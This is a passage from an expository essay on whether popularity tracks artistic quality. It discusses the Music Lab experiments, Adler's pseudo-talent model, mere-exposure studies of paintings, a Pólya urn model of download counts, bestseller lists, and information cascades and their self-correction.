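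The strongest form of this view holds that once we know which groups like a song and how they came to like it, there is no further question of whether it is good. Popularity could not mismeasure quality, because there would be no separate quality to measure. An independent share would show what people with a certain upbringing choose before they influence each other over these songs. A song's failure in an influence world would be only a departure from that group's earlier taste.

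In the Music Lab experiment, a song's share of downloads among people who chose independently partly predicted its success among people who could see others' choices. This is evidence against an extreme version of constructionism, in which a song's success depends only on what happens after its release. But a constructionist can reply that American teenagers had learned their tastes from the same radio stations. The results don't show whether their tastes overlapped because of a shared upbringing or a shared human response to good music.

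A better reply is that a judgment can have social causes and still be correct. People learn arithmetic from teachers, and their sums can still be right. The comparison is limited, because we can check a sum without asking what anyone was taught, but we can check a judgment about a song only against other judgments. Still, it shows that constructionists need more than a history of how people acquired their tastes. They also need evidence that people would come to like whatever works they were exposed to and brought up with, regardless of what those works were like.

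### Popularity as a source of value

Adler first argued in 1985 that popularity can be one of the things people value. The more people know about an artist, the more they enjoy the work, and they learn by listening, reading about the artist and talking to others. Reading and talking are easier if the artist is already popular. It can therefore make sense to choose what others choose, even if their taste is no better.

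A simple formula, which is not Adler's own, makes the consequence easier to see. Let qᵢ be the enjoyment a listener would get from artist i if nobody else listened, mᵢ the share of people who do listen, and b the value of having company. The listener's total enjoyment is then

vᵢ = qᵢ + b × mᵢ.

Suppose q is 6 for artist A and 5 for artist B, and b is 4. If everybody listens to B, each person gets 5 + 4 = 9, and a person who switches to A while the others stay gets about 6. Each person therefore does better by staying with B, although they would each get 10 if they all listened to A. B's popularity adds 4 of the 9 points of enjoyment that each person gets from B, but it is not evidence that B was the better choice to begin with.

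In Adler's model, the rival artists are equally talented, and one of them gets the first few extra listeners by chance. Adler contrasts this with the theory of Sherwin Rosen, who thinks that stars are more talented than their rivals, but that recordings let small differences in talent produce enormous differences in success. If Rosen is right, popularity ranks artists correctly by talent but exaggerates the gaps between them, whereas in Adler's model even the ranking may have nothing to do with talent.

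Fans will usually not notice that an unknown artist is as talented as a star, because they know far more about the star, which makes the unknown seem worse. Adler calls the result a hierarchy of "pseudo-talent", which success creates and which then appears to justify that success. A fair comparison of two artists would require the listener to know the same amount about each.

Music Lab came close to meeting that condition, because participants knew almost nothing about any of the bands. The independent shares also leave out any pleasure listeners may get from sharing a song with their friends, since nobody in the independent group could tell which songs were popular. Leaving this out helps in measuring what the songs contributed by themselves, but it is a drawback for a radio station that wants to please its audience.

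Adler's argument is a weak defence of the counts in the influence worlds. Participants had no way to discuss the songs on the site, and no newspaper wrote about the bands' success there, so the winning songs' popularity probably added little to participants' enjoyment of them. The defence is much stronger in a real market, where people do talk about music.

### Repeated exposure to paintings

Psychologists use the term "mere exposure effect" for people's tendency to like a thing more after they have encountered it several times, even if they don't remember it. Cutting (2003) investigated whether this effect helps keep famous paintings famous. The study used 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by the same artist, from about the same period and with similar subjects. To estimate how often people had seen each picture, Cutting and an assistant spent 20 months counting reproductions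 in Cornell University's libraries, and found 4,232 in 980 books.

A class of 166 students then saw the pairs side by side and marked the picture they liked better. On 59 percent of trials, they preferred the one that appeared more often in the books. They said they recognised fewer than 3 percent of the pictures, so few of them can have chosen a picture because they knew it was famous. A group of 63 schoolchildren, aged about six to nine, preferred the more frequent picture on 51 percent of trials, close to chance.

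Exposure would explain these results, but so would quality. Publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, and adults may be able to see that they are better while children cannot yet. Some of Cutting's colleagues suggested that viewers were judging quality. Cutting replied, "I don't believe this for a moment", and tested the idea on another class. Over 21 lectures, students saw pictures from 51 of the pairs for about two seconds each, without comment. The picture that was rarer in the books appeared four times and the more common one only once. When 116 students then chose between them, they preferred the picture that was more common in the books 48 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same pairs in the first class.

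The two classes were two years apart, and Cutting did not assign students to them at random. But the rarer picture gained in 41 of the 50 pairs that showed any change, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. Exposure fairly clearly affected what the students liked, but it is much less clear that quality had no effect. Cutting admits that quality could play a part, though he prefers to explain everything by exposure. He also assumes that famous works deserve their place and that many obscure ones deserve it equally, which is close to Adler's view of stars.

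All the pictures in that study were by respected painters. Meskin and colleagues wanted to know how exposure affects people's liking for bad art. They chose the American painter Thomas Kinkade as their bad artist and the Victorian painter John Everett Millais as their good one, using little-known works by Millais that roughly matched Kinkade's subjects and colours. *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports that 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their liking for the Millais paintings did not change significantly.

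Meskin and his co-authors think that repeated viewing helped the students see what was wrong with the Kinkades, much as a badly made beer tastes worse after several sips. If so, the effect of exposure depends partly on artistic value, and a sceptic cannot claim that people will come to like whatever they see most. The experiment does count against that claim, at least for these paintings, but it does not show that low value caused the decline. The researchers chose Kinkade as the bad painter largely on their own judgment and that of critics, and because they used only one good painter and one bad one, any other difference between Kinkade and Millais could be responsible. Cutting mentions an earlier study of abstract paintings in which exposure raised or lowered liking depending on whether people's first reaction was favourable. The students may therefore have tired of pictures they disliked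 from the start, although Meskin and colleagues argue that the Kinkades were not "negative" in the sense psychologists usually mean.

*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013), a blog post about the experiment, proposes as a rough test that repeated exposure should make people like bad art less and other art more. The experiment's results support only the first half, since liking for the Millais paintings did not increase significantly. The researchers also considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as a bad artist in a follow-up, but dropped him when they began to like his paintings, because by their criteria they should have come to like bad paintings less. Choosing examples of bad art this way makes it harder for the next experiment to prove the researchers wrong.

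### Tastes formed before the experiment

These experiments affect step 4 because hiding the download counts removes only one kind of social influence. Cutting's first class saw nobody else's choices, but publishers and curators had probably already influenced what the students liked by deciding which pictures to reproduce and display. People in Music Lab's independent condition had also been exposed to years of radio, advertising and friends' recommendations before the experiment.

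That history could hardly have affected their liking for individual songs, since almost nobody had heard them before. It would have to affect their liking for kinds of music, so that someone who had heard a lot of guitar bands would tend to like a new one. Nanay points out that neither Cutting nor Meskin tested this effect. Seeing a landscape by Alfred Sisley several times may raise a person's liking for it, but neither experiment measured whether it also raises liking for Sisley's other work. Nanay therefore thinks that neither supports a general conclusion about whether artistic value exists.

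Exposure could still plausibly make people like a whole kind of thing, including examples they have not encountered. Nanay cites an experiment in which people who had seen several faces came to prefer a composite of them that they had never seen. He also suggests that film critics who grew up on Antonioni and Bergman like Béla Tarr because his films have similar composition. If music works the same way, a Music Lab song that resembled the hits of 2004 had an advantage before anyone clicked on it, and its independent share partly reflects what other people had chosen in earlier years. The weak agreement between the audiences of experiments 2 and 3 would fit this explanation, but the audiences also differed in age, sex and country.

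The exposure experiments also complicate the idea of considered liking. Hume and Meskin think that people need repeated exposure to judge a work properly, but Cutting's results suggest that exposure can raise liking for reasons unrelated to merit. A fairer measure would play every song to every participant the same number of times, perhaps five over several weeks, before asking for ratings. Participants would have time to notice faults, and no song would gain from being played more than the others. They would still bring their old listening habits. Recruiting people who had never heard music would avoid that problem, but they would lack the practice that Hume thinks a worthwhile judgment requires.

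## How other people's choices enter a download count

According to step 5 of the argument, visible counts break the link between a song's popularity and what people would choose alone. A song's download count depends on how many visitors try it and how many of those keep it, so other people's choices can affect it only by changing the trial rate, the conversion rate or both. They can do this in at least four ways.

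### Four routes

Other people's choices enter a download count most simply through position. Shops and websites put popular items where customers see them first, and a visitor who clicks on the top song in a sorted list may not know or care that earlier downloads put it there.

Someone without time to try 48 songs may also use download counts to judge quality, reasoning that a song with many downloads is probably better than one with few. This is sensible if earlier visitors judged for themselves. But in an influence world most of them had looked at the counts too, so forty downloads represented fewer than forty independent opinions, and later visitors could not tell how many fewer.

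Some people want to choose what others choose, whether or not the popular item is better. They may want something to talk about, which is part of the pleasure Adler describes, or they may feel safer with a conventional choice. This desire would mostly raise the trial rate, but it could also raise the conversion rate if visitors kept a dull song because many others had it.

Lastly, people may enjoy a song more because they know it is popular. This would raise the conversion rate, and therefore the count, even if no more people tried the song.

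*Why is the Pack Persuasive?* (Lynn, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar list of explanations and notes that researchers have discussed them far more often than tested them. The explanations are hard to tell apart because they all predict that popular things will become more popular.

Other people's choices can affect a download count even if no one is especially fond of the majority's choice. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, imagines a town where 60 people are eating in restaurant A and 40 in restaurant B. A newcomer who picks one of them at random and goes to the same restaurant has a 60 percent chance of ending up in A. Researchers in Acerbi's field call this "conformity" only if the chance is higher than 60 percent. Copying one person at random leaves A's share unchanged on average, while conformity increases it.

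### The urn model

Krumme and colleagues used a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, to describe how individual decisions on Music Lab could add up to the inequality and unpredictability that Salganik and his co-authors had measured. The urn holds balls of different colours. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so a colour that comes up early is more likely to come up again. On Music Lab, the songs are the colours, and each download adds a ball.

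The model has two steps. In the first, a visitor picks a song to try. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* gives the probability that the next listen goes to song i as

pᵢ = vᵢ(αAᵢ + dᵢ) / [v₁(αA₁ + d₁) + v₂(αA₂ + d₂) + … + v₄₈(αA₄₈ + d₄₈)].

- Aᵢ is the attraction of the song's title, which Krumme and colleagues derive from the listens in the independent condition. It is convenient to express it as a share of all listens there, so that the 48 values add up to 1.
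- dᵢ is the number of downloads the song has had so far in this world.
- vᵢ is the visibility of the song's current position on the screen, estimated from how often people in the independent condition clicked on whatever song was there.
- α is a constant, the same for every song, that sets how much the titles count for compared with the downloads.

In the second step, the visitor downloads the song with probability cᵢ, its conversion rate in the independent condition. A download raises dᵢ by one. The conversion rate does not depend on how many downloads the song already has, so social influence can affect only the first step. Later visitors cannot see listens, so listens have no direct effect on them.

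If visitors see no counts, the dᵢ terms drop out and α cancels, which leaves

pᵢ = vᵢAᵢ / (v₁A₁ + v₂A₂ + … + v₄₈A₄₈).

Krumme and colleagues simulated eight worlds for each experiment, with 2,700 listens per world for experiment 1 and 2,500 for experiment 2. The simulations best reproduced the real results when α was 900 for experiment 1 and 200 for experiment 2.

A larger α means weaker influence, because the titles have a total weight of α and the counts have a total weight equal to the number of downloads so far. In experiment 2, the two weights were equal after 200 downloads, which an average world reached after about 140 of its 700 visitors. By the end, an average world had about 1,010 downloads, and the counts had five times the weight of the titles. In experiment 1, an average world finished with about 830 downloads, which was not quite enough for the counts to equal the titles in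 weight.

Dividing α by 48 gives the number of downloads that had the same effect on clicks as an average title, which was about 19 in the grid of experiment 1 and about 4 in the list of experiment 2. In the list, a song with an average title and about four downloads therefore attracted as many clicks as a song with no downloads and a title twice as attractive, if their positions were equally good.

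| | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, influence: Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Experiment 1, influence: unpredictability | 0.0072 | 0.008 |
| Experiment 1, independent: Gini coefficient | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Experiment 2, influence: Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Experiment 2, influence: unpredictability | 0.012 | 0.0127 |
| Experiment 2, independent: Gini coefficient | 0.22 | 0.20 |

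The simulations agree closely with experiment 2. This is less impressive because Krumme and colleagues chose α to produce the agreement, but a single value had to fit both inequality and unpredictability, and the simulations also roughly matched the changes in both measures during the experiment. For experiment 1, the simulated worlds are too unequal. Some of the excess appears even in the independent condition, where α plays no part, so the model's treatment of social influence cannot explain all of it.

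Krumme and colleagues suggest that α was higher in experiment 1 because visitors could see the whole grid without scrolling and so used the counts differently. Another possible reason is that visitors who see a list sorted by downloads can tell which songs are ahead even if they ignore the numbers. The visibility values come from pages in random order, so they cannot include this effect, and the fitting procedure may have compensated with a lower α. The two experiments also had different participants.

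### From a chance download to a lasting lead

Suppose a site offers two songs, X and Y. Their titles are equally attractive, each worth four downloads, which is about the average for experiment 2. Anyone who tries either song has a 40 percent chance of downloading it. Assume for now that their positions on the page are equally good. One possible start is as follows.

| Visitor | Chance of trying X | What the visitor does | Downloads of X and Y afterwards |
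|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/8 = 50% | Tries X and downloads it | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 5/9 = 56% | Tries Y and does not download it | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 5/9 = 56% | Tries X and does not download it | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | 5/9 = 56% | Tries X and downloads it | 2 and 0 |
| 5 | 6/10 = 60% | Tries Y and does not download it | 2 and 0 |

Two of the five listens led to a download, as expected with a conversion rate of 40 percent, and in another world both downloads could have gone to Y. But the sixth visitor is now one and a half times as likely to try X as Y.

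On average, X's share of the total weight stays the same as more people arrive, even though the songs are equally good. X now has 60 percent of the weight, so on average it will get six of the next ten downloads. That takes the weights from 6 and 4 to 12 and 8, and X still has 60 percent. Its share can drift up or down by chance, but it has no tendency to return to half. The drift also slows as the weights grow. Once they have reached 600 and 400, ten downloads in a row for Y would lower the chance of trying X only from 60 to 59.4 percent. The first few visitors therefore affect the outcome far more than later ones.

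If many such worlds ran for a long time, one song would end up with more than two thirds of the downloads in about 35 percent of them. If each title were worth 19 downloads, as in the grid of experiment 1, this would happen in only about 4 percent of them.

Sorting the page makes the early lead larger. Suppose the site moves X to the top after its first download, and the top position gets twice as many clicks as the one below. The second visitor's chance of trying X then rises from 56 percent to (2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 4), or 71 percent. X now gets more than its current share of new downloads, so its lead tends to grow instead of just persisting.

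Real songs also differ in their conversion rates, so some gain more downloads per listen than others. When Krumme and colleagues ran the model for experiment 2 to 100,000 listens, downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51, because more listens went to songs with high conversion rates. But the hits still differed between worlds. With forty times as many listens, unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69.

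### Separating position from popularity

In experiment 2 a song's position depended on its download count, so the results cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the count. In experiment 1 the site arranged the songs at random, and the counts still had some effect. Epstein and colleagues cite a study by Hogg and Lerman in which position had twice as much effect as social influence.

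In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) varied rank and visible popularity separately, using screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. Each of the 585 participants saw three feeds of ten posts and had two minutes per feed to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that the same post appeared at different ranks, and hid the numbers of upvotes and comments from some participants.

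Posts at the top of the feed received 13.3 percent of all selections, and posts at the bottom received 9.0 percent. In a statistical model that adjusted for the posts and the participants' interests, the odds of selecting a post were about 40 percent lower in the bottom half of the feed than at the top. The odds fell by 6.6 percent with each lower rank, whether or not participants could see the votes. Only 27 of the 585 participants said position had influenced them.

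Participants also rated some of the posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality, and a post's rank did not significantly affect its ratings. People seem to have clicked on higher-ranked posts more often without thinking they were better, although they judged the posts from screenshots and had not read them in full.

Showing the votes had no significant effect on what people selected. The estimated effect was a 14 percent increase in the odds, but the data were compatible with anything from a 23 percent decrease to a 63 percent increase, so this is weak evidence that votes do not matter. Every post in the experiment had also already reached the popular feed. Chan and colleagues suggest that vote counts did little to distinguish these posts, whereas on Music Lab the counts separated hits from songs that hardly anyone had downloaded.

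A published bestseller list can affect sales by several routes at once. Its effect is hard to measure because a book gets onto the list by selling well, so high sales afterward are weak evidence that the list caused them. To separate the two, Sorensen (2007), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, used weekly sales figures for hardcover fiction, the delay between sales and the New York Times list that reports them, and the list's mistakes. According to Slate, Sorensen found 109 hardcover fiction books that the newspaper had wrongly left out in 2001 and 2002. Their sales indicate how books sell when they qualify for the list but do not appear on it.

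Sorensen found that appearing on the bestseller list raised sales modestly for the average book and considerably more for books by first-time authors. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Surprising Impact of the Bestseller List* (2004) reports Sorensen's view that most buyers seem to use the list to judge what is worth reading. That would explain the larger effect for first-time authors, since readers know the least about them.

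The other routes would explain it too. Booksellers typically move a listed book to the front of the shop and cut its price by as much as 40 percent, but a famous author's book is probably at the front already. Readers who want to read what everyone else is reading can expect a famous author to be popular without seeing a list. The omitted books may also have been unusual. According to Slate, the newspaper gives booksellers a form naming the titles its editors expect to sell, with space to write in others. Some critics think this makes it harder for quiet word-of-mouth hits to reach the list. If most of the 109 books were hits of this kind, they are not an ideal comparison for the books that made it.

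### Whether a count changes what people like

Krumme and colleagues conclude that on Music Lab other people's choices affected which songs visitors tried but not whether they then downloaded them. If so, a conversion rate from an influence world is as good a measure as one from the independent condition, and social influence distorts only the trial rate. They also conclude that people used the counts as information and were not trying to fit in.

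Trial rates and conversion rates were almost unrelated in the independent condition, where nobody saw a count. This means that an attractive title does not make people keep a song, but a high count still might. The fit of the urn model is better evidence that counts do not affect conversion, because the model reproduces the real inequality and unpredictability while keeping every conversion rate fixed. However, if counts had a modest effect on conversion, a lower fitted α could have masked it.

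Salganik gives figures that allow a more direct check.

| | Conversion rate, independent | Conversion rate, influence | Mean rating, independent | Mean rating, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 29.3% | 30.2% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Experiment 2 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Experiment 3 | 14.3% | 19.3% | 2.55 | 2.70 |

The differences in the first two experiments are about one percentage point and could be due to chance. In experiment 3, which had an older audience, people who saw download counts downloaded about a third more of the songs they heard, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

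The counts did not necessarily make people in the influence worlds like the songs more. People there heard a different mix of songs, weighted toward popular ones, which listeners tend to keep. The fourth experiment also suggests that the mix matters, because the conversion rate was clearly above that of the independent condition only where the counts were true, and not where Salganik and Watts had inverted them.

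In *Is Popular More Likeable?*, Lynn, Walker and Peterson (2016) used the Music Lab data to study whether a song's popularity affected how much people privately liked it, and whether the effect was the same for songs with high and low intrinsic appeal. They found that popularity could make people like a song more, but only if the song had lower intrinsic appeal. In their view, this helps explain how "bad" songs sometimes overtake better ones, but not how good songs become superstars.

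Both conclusions could be roughly right. Krumme and colleagues judged their model by totals for all 48 songs, and an effect confined to weak songs would hardly change those totals if most weak songs got few listens. Popularity could also make a listener like a song more without leading to a download. If it raises the listener's opinion from two stars to two and a half, the listener will probably still not want to keep the song.

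The Music Lab data are not ideal for testing whether seeing a song's download count changes how people rate it. The site assigned people to worlds at random, but people chose which songs to hear. Those who try a song because of its count may have different tastes from those who try it because of its title. A song's popularity in a world also depends partly on how much its first listeners there liked it, so popularity and ratings can be correlated even if later listeners weren't influenced. In a better test, experimenters would choose the songs each person hears, assign the counts at random, and then ask for ratings.

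The two experiments in *Why is the Pack Persuasive?* resemble this design, except that people judged potential teammates instead of songs. In the first, 103 people chose a partner for a word game after seeing two candidates' practice scores. The weaker candidate's average competence rating rose from 3.4 to 3.8 out of 5 when participants read that 85 percent of earlier players had wanted that candidate.

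The second experiment involved 200 people and a game that supposedly depended on "contrast sensitivity", a skill the researchers had made up. When popularity was the only meaningful difference between two potential partners, 71 percent of participants picked the more popular one, whom they also expected to be more skilled. But after they had played alongside their partner, the partner's popularity no longer affected their judgment.

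This supports Krumme and colleagues' view that other people's choices matter most before someone has experience of their own. However, a teammate's score is easier to judge than a song, and other people's opinions may matter for longer when there is no score. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* reports a result that also fits this view. The researchers influenced which reviewers opened the discussions of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviewers had already scored the papers, and the opening opinion had no significant effect on which papers the conference accepted.

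### Songs that cost money

Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, in *Songs of a Future Past* (2018), tested how counts affect choices when people have time to try every song. Their 1,107 participants, nearly all university students in Italy and Albania, sat in a computer lab where they could listen to ten American hits from 1968, which almost none of them knew. Songs cost 0.99 euros each, and the researchers gave every participant enough money for two.

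A control group saw the ten songs in a grid, in random order and without ratings or counts. Other groups saw the same kind of grid with star ratings or download counts based on the control group's choices, or received a recommendation after their first download. None of these cues significantly changed any song's share of downloads, but they did affect how much people listened. Participants averaged 13.0 listens in the control group and 14.6 in the group that saw download counts.

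Another group saw the songs in a scrolling list, ordered by the control group's downloads, with only three visible at a time. There, every song's share of listens changed significantly, and the top two positions received 45 percent of the downloads. Some of that must be because the songs at the top were the control group's favourites. But position mattered even in the grids, where the order was random and the first slot got up to 5 percent more downloads than others.

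Antenore and colleagues think people follow the crowd when there is too much to explore. They think their participants made up their own minds because they had only ten songs to explore, were supervised in a lab and had money at stake. Epstein and colleagues point out that the two-step model, in which counts affect only what people try, would also explain the result.

The study is therefore fairly weak evidence against the idea that popularity makes people like or keep a song. With groups of this size and such a strict test, a song with a tenth of the downloads would have had to gain or lose about six percentage points for the change to be significant. The counts also came from the control group's choices, so no participant saw an unappealing song with a high count, which is the case where Lynn, Walker and Peterson found an effect.

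The number of songs may matter less than the time available. Berlin, Bernard and Fürst (2015), in *Time spent on New Songs*, gave French teenagers two songs at a time, a chart hit and one by an unsigned artist, with 90 seconds to listen and one chance to switch. Participants who saw earlier listeners' average ratings spent 33 percent of their time on the unsigned artists, compared with 40 percent among those who saw no ratings. In a third group, where the songs had prices and those by unsigned artists were nearly always cheaper, the share was 52 percent. The groups had only 33 to 41 members each and came partly from different school districts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but other people's opinions seem to have guided the teenagers even with only two songs to choose from.

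### A random first vote

On a discussion site, readers can usually see a comment and its score together, so they do not need the score to decide whether to try the comment. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment in this setting that was much larger than any of those on songs. It covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly gave some comments a positive first vote and others a negative one, and left the rest alone for comparison. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, Aral explains that they needed to do this at random because a high score may mean that a comment is good or that early votes attracted more votes, and ordinary data cannot show which.

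A positive first vote made the next person to see the comment 32 percent more likely to vote for it, and comments that received one ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average. The effect depended on the topic and on whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

Muchnik and colleagues attribute the increase partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting. This is the strongest evidence here that popularity can affect people's judgments as well as what they look at. But voting takes only one click, so some readers may have gone along with the score without liking the comment any better. The false positive votes also attracted more positive votes, but when the researchers had given a comment a negative vote, later readers tended to correct it with positive ones.

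## When popularity corrects itself and when it locks in

The false votes in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment show that an error in a popularity count can fade or grow. Popularity corrects itself when it moves back towards the order that independent choices would give. It locks in when one of two options keeps a lasting majority even though people would choose it less often if both were equally popular. If errors usually correct themselves, ten years of strong sales are better evidence of a book's quality than one good first month, but if errors lock in, they may be no better.

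### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives a reason to expect errors to last even if nobody wants to fit in. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Adopting costs ½ and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability and the same value for everyone. Each person has one private piece of evidence, or signal, which is right with probability p. People see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

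Suppose p is 0.7. Ana goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Say she adopts. Ben can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he adopts too, and if it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. Say he also adopts. Carla now knows that Ana had a favourable signal and that Ben probably did, which makes it 75 percent likely that adopting is right. An unfavourable signal of her own would only lower this to 57 percent, so she adopts whatever her signal is. David therefore can't infer Carla's signal from her choice, so he is in the same position she was and adopts too, as does everyone after him. Bikhchandani and his co-authors call this an informational cascade.

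If Ana and Ben choose differently, their evidence cancels out and Carla is in the position Ana started in. After two people, there is a 59.5 percent chance of a cascade on the right option, a 19.5 percent chance of one on the wrong option, and a 21 percent chance that the process starts again with the next pair. Adding up over all pairs gives

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

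For p = 0.7 this is 0.39 / 1.58, or 0.247, so the crowd settles on the wrong option about a quarter of the time. It also settles quickly, since the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,500.

If 101 people with equally good signals chose without seeing one another, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 tries. People in a cascade have the same evidence but stop using it. A visitor who sees a thousand adoptions in a row should be no more than 75 percent sure that adopting is right, because the last 998 people would have adopted whatever their own signals were. If people could see each other's signals as well as their choices, the evidence would keep accumulating, and a long run of unfavourable signals would eventually reverse the crowd's choice.

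Cascades are also easy to break. Bikhchandani and his colleagues were at least as interested in this as in the errors, because they wanted to explain why whole societies change their habits after small shocks. Suppose that after those thousand adoptions somebody publishes a test result that counts against adopting, and that the test is also right 70 percent of the time. The probability that adopting is right falls from 75 to 57 percent. If the next person has an unfavourable signal too, it falls to 36 percent and that person rejects. Choices then depend on private signals again, so later people can learn from those choices.

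The model assumes that one option is right for everybody and that nobody can gather more evidence before deciding. Apart from differences in taste, this roughly describes a Music Lab visitor choosing which of 48 unfamiliar songs to play. The model fits download decisions less well, because a visitor who had just listened to a song could ignore other people's choices when deciding whether to download it.

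### Cascades in the laboratory

Most laboratory tests of the theory had used queues too short to show whether a cascade lasts, with only six people in the best known. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues used queues of 20 and 40 in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007). An earlier working paper by Goeree and colleagues describes the procedure. One urn held mostly blue balls and another mostly red ones, and a die roll determined which urn was in use. Each student privately saw the colour of one ball, which pointed to the right urn with probability 5/9 or 6/9, depending on the session. The students then took turns guessing which urn was in use, with all earlier guesses shown on their screens. They earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one.

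Only 25 of 322 queues ended in an unbroken cascade, though according to the theory almost all of them should have. Typically, a cascade formed, lasted for a few guesses and broke, and then another formed. The average number of cascades per queue was between 3 and 7.5, depending on the queue's length and how informative the balls were.

Of the students who broke a cascade, 84 percent had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so a break was a good sign of contrary evidence. Breaks also allowed learning to restart, since more than three quarters of the guesses directly after a break agreed with the guesser's own ball. They favored the right answer because students in a wrong cascade drew contradictory balls more often. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right in over 21 percent of cases, but after a right cascade broke, the next was wrong in under 6 percent.

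Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their expected payoff more, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. Going against the crowd lowers the expected payoff less for people whose own ball contradicts it, so they do it more often. Choices therefore always give a little information about private evidence, and beliefs converge on the truth as the queue gets longer.

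A queue of forty people was usually too short for a wrong cascade to correct itself. After a wrong cascade broke, the students went back to the same wrong urn nearly four times out of five. In one further session, the ball a student drew indicated the correct urn three quarters of the time, and cascades lasted until the end in 28 of 30 queues. Better evidence makes a cascade more likely to be right, but it also seems to make people less willing to leave one.

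The students also differed from the model when the evidence was balanced, following their own ball in 85 percent of cases instead of choosing at random. That makes early guesses more informative. With signals that are right 70 percent of the time, it would reduce the theoretical chance of a wrong cascade from 25 to 19 percent.

### False counts on Music Lab

Songs have no correct answer that an experimenter can set in advance, so an experiment with songs has to create a false popularity order and see whether it lasts. Salganik and Watts did this in the fourth Music Lab experiment, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*. The experiment had 12,207 participants and showed the songs in a sorted list, as experiment 2 had.

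The counts were true for a start-up period. Salganik and Watts then inverted them in two worlds and kept showing the true counts in another. In the inverted worlds, the most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second with the 47th, the third with the 46th, and so on. Participants who arrived later did not know about the swap.

The rank correlation between a song's popularity and its independent share was 0.82 in the world with true counts, and 0.40 and 0.45 in the inverted worlds. The false counts therefore weakened the agreement by about half but did not reverse it. The song that had been first before the inversion recovered its popularity after restarting from the bottom of a list of 48, but the song that had been second did not. Salganik and Watts concluded that for most songs the false popularity had become real to some extent, but that the market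 as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs recovered.

The inverted worlds also produced about a quarter fewer downloads. Visitors tend to click near the top of the list, which now held songs that few listeners wanted to keep. A visitor who tried three or four of them might well leave without downloading anything. Rankings and shares of downloads would not show this drop in total downloads.

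### The case for self-correction

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt interprets the same data more optimistically. He argues that false popularity usually disappears if people can still choose the better option. An inferior option A keeps its lead only if people follow the crowd so closely that the chance of the next person choosing A is at least as large as A's share of past choices.

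Van de Rijt illustrates this with an option, A, that 15 percent of people would choose on their own but that 95 percent of the first choosers happened to pick. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and to the crowd, 55 percent of the next group will choose A, halfway between 15 and 95. If the two groups are the same size, A's share of all choices is now 75 percent, so 45 percent of the following group will choose it. The share keeps falling toward 15 percent, even though the crowd strongly influences everyone after the first group.

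To see whether real people behave like this, van de Rijt looked at earlier experiments in which researchers had made an inferior option look popular. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, several actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and 37 percent of subjects' answers agreed with them. When one person gave the right answer, this fell to 9 percent. In a tasting experiment, four false ratings favoured a wine that the researchers had tainted with vinegar, but only 17 percent of participants rated it above the untainted one. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, when about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next ones were. In each case, the inferior option received a smaller share of the new choices than it appeared to have had before. However, most of these studies observed only one step, so the rest of the recovery is an extrapolation.

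The Music Lab experiment followed people for longer in its inverted worlds. The inversion put the song with the lower independent share ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs. In all 20 pairs, in both worlds, the better song's share of the pair's new downloads was larger than its share of the pair's displayed count. In most of them, it also got more new downloads than the other song.

This can be true even though Salganik and Watts found that the second song did not recover. A song that starts far behind can get more downloads than its rival for some time before its total catches up, and visitors see the total. The evidence for the best song is also uneven. Among the later half of the participants, it got 99 downloads to the worst song's 58 in one world, but only 75 to 74 in the other. Even that near tie is a considerable recovery for a song that visitors had to scroll past 47 others to find.

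Van de Rijt also divided the downloads in each of the original 16 influence worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half with the independent ranking. The rank correlation was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. Hashemi and colleagues calculated that the average rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in experiment 1 and from 0.575 to 0.660 in experiment 2. Small samples limit how high the correlation can be. When van de Rijt drew samples as large as the later halves from the independent condition itself, their correlations with the full independent ranking were 0.79 for experiment 1 and 0.75 for experiment 2. The later average was therefore close to the maximum in experiment 1, but still well below it in experiment 2, which used a sorted list.

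The correlation fell in only one world. In both halves there, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere beat the song that came first in the seven other worlds of that experiment. Van de Rijt acknowledges that this conflicts with self-correction, although it could be chance.

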